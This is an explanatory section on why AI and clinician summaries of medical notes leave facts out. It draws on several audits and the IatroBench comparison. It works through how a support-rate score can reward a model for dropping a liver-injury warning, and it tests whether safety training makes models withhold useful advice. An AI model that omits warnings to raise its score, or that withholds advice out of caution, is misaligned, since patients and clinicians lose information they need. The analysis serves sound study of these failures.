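### Why answers leave things out

A source usually contains far more than an answer can, so an answer with ten claims can leave out hundreds of facts, while at most ten of its claims can be false. Lin and colleagues found that clinicians' summaries of hospital stays directly included only 5.9% of the sentences in the patients' notes.

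People also leave things out when they summarize. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in one of the two collections of clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI summary higher in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it hadn't left out important information.

Omissions may also have become more prominent because models now add less. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share of emergency summaries with hallucinations fell from 64% to 42%, and the share with contradictions fell from 36% to 10%. The share with omissions fell only slightly, from 50% to 47%.

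Limited length only partly explains omissions. GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter than GPT-3.5's, yet slightly fewer of them had omissions. Draper and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of a note and its number of errors, although 56 notes are too few to rule one out. Das and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 characters, but two models left out the need to monitor a patient's liver function in summaries of only 505 and 617 characters. Both summaries had room for it, so the omissions reflect poor selection of content rather than the length limit.

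The seven models that Das and colleagues tested showed some trade-off between covering more and adding less. Phi3 wrote the longest summaries, covered the most follow-up instructions (55%) and made the most additions, while Gemma2 wrote the shortest, covered 30% and made the fewest. But Qwen2.5 covered 51% with summaries less than half as long as Phi3's and fewer than half as many additions, so a model can cover more instructions without making many more additions.

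Some omissions come from how a model answers by default. When Wu and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models did better. Specialized clinical search tools did worse, probably because their developers had already tuned them for medical advice.

Scoring can encourage models to say less. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximize its support rate. Another claim raises the expected rate only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. Take a draft with ten claims, nine of them supported, and a possible warning about liver injury that has an 80% chance of passing the check. With the warning, the expected support rate is

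(9 + 0.8) / 11 ≈ 89%.

Without it, the rate is 90%, so the model scores higher by leaving the warning out.

With a score that adds up points, saying more can pay off. If a supported claim earns one point and an unsupported one costs *c* points, a claim with probability *p* of being supported is worth including when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The more harshly a developer penalizes additions, the more the model should omit. With *c* = 2, it should include any claim with more than a two-thirds chance of being correct, so it gives the warning. With *c* = 9, the threshold rises to 90%, so it leaves the warning out.

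None of these audits compares a model before and after such training, so they can't show how much it contributes. *IatroBench* indirectly tests a related idea, that training models to be cautious makes them withhold useful advice. It ranked Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 in advance as the models with the most safety training, so they should have omitted the most if caution caused omissions. But Opus had the lowest omission harm of the six models (0.79) and GPT-5.2 scored 1.13, while Llama 4 had the highest (2.28).

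Opus and GPT-5.2 caused much less harm through bad advice (0.16 and 0.09) than Llama 4 and Mistral (about 0.6). Omissions therefore made up a larger share of the harm from Opus and GPT-5.2, even though Opus omitted less than any other model. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in ability and an Opus model did the scoring.
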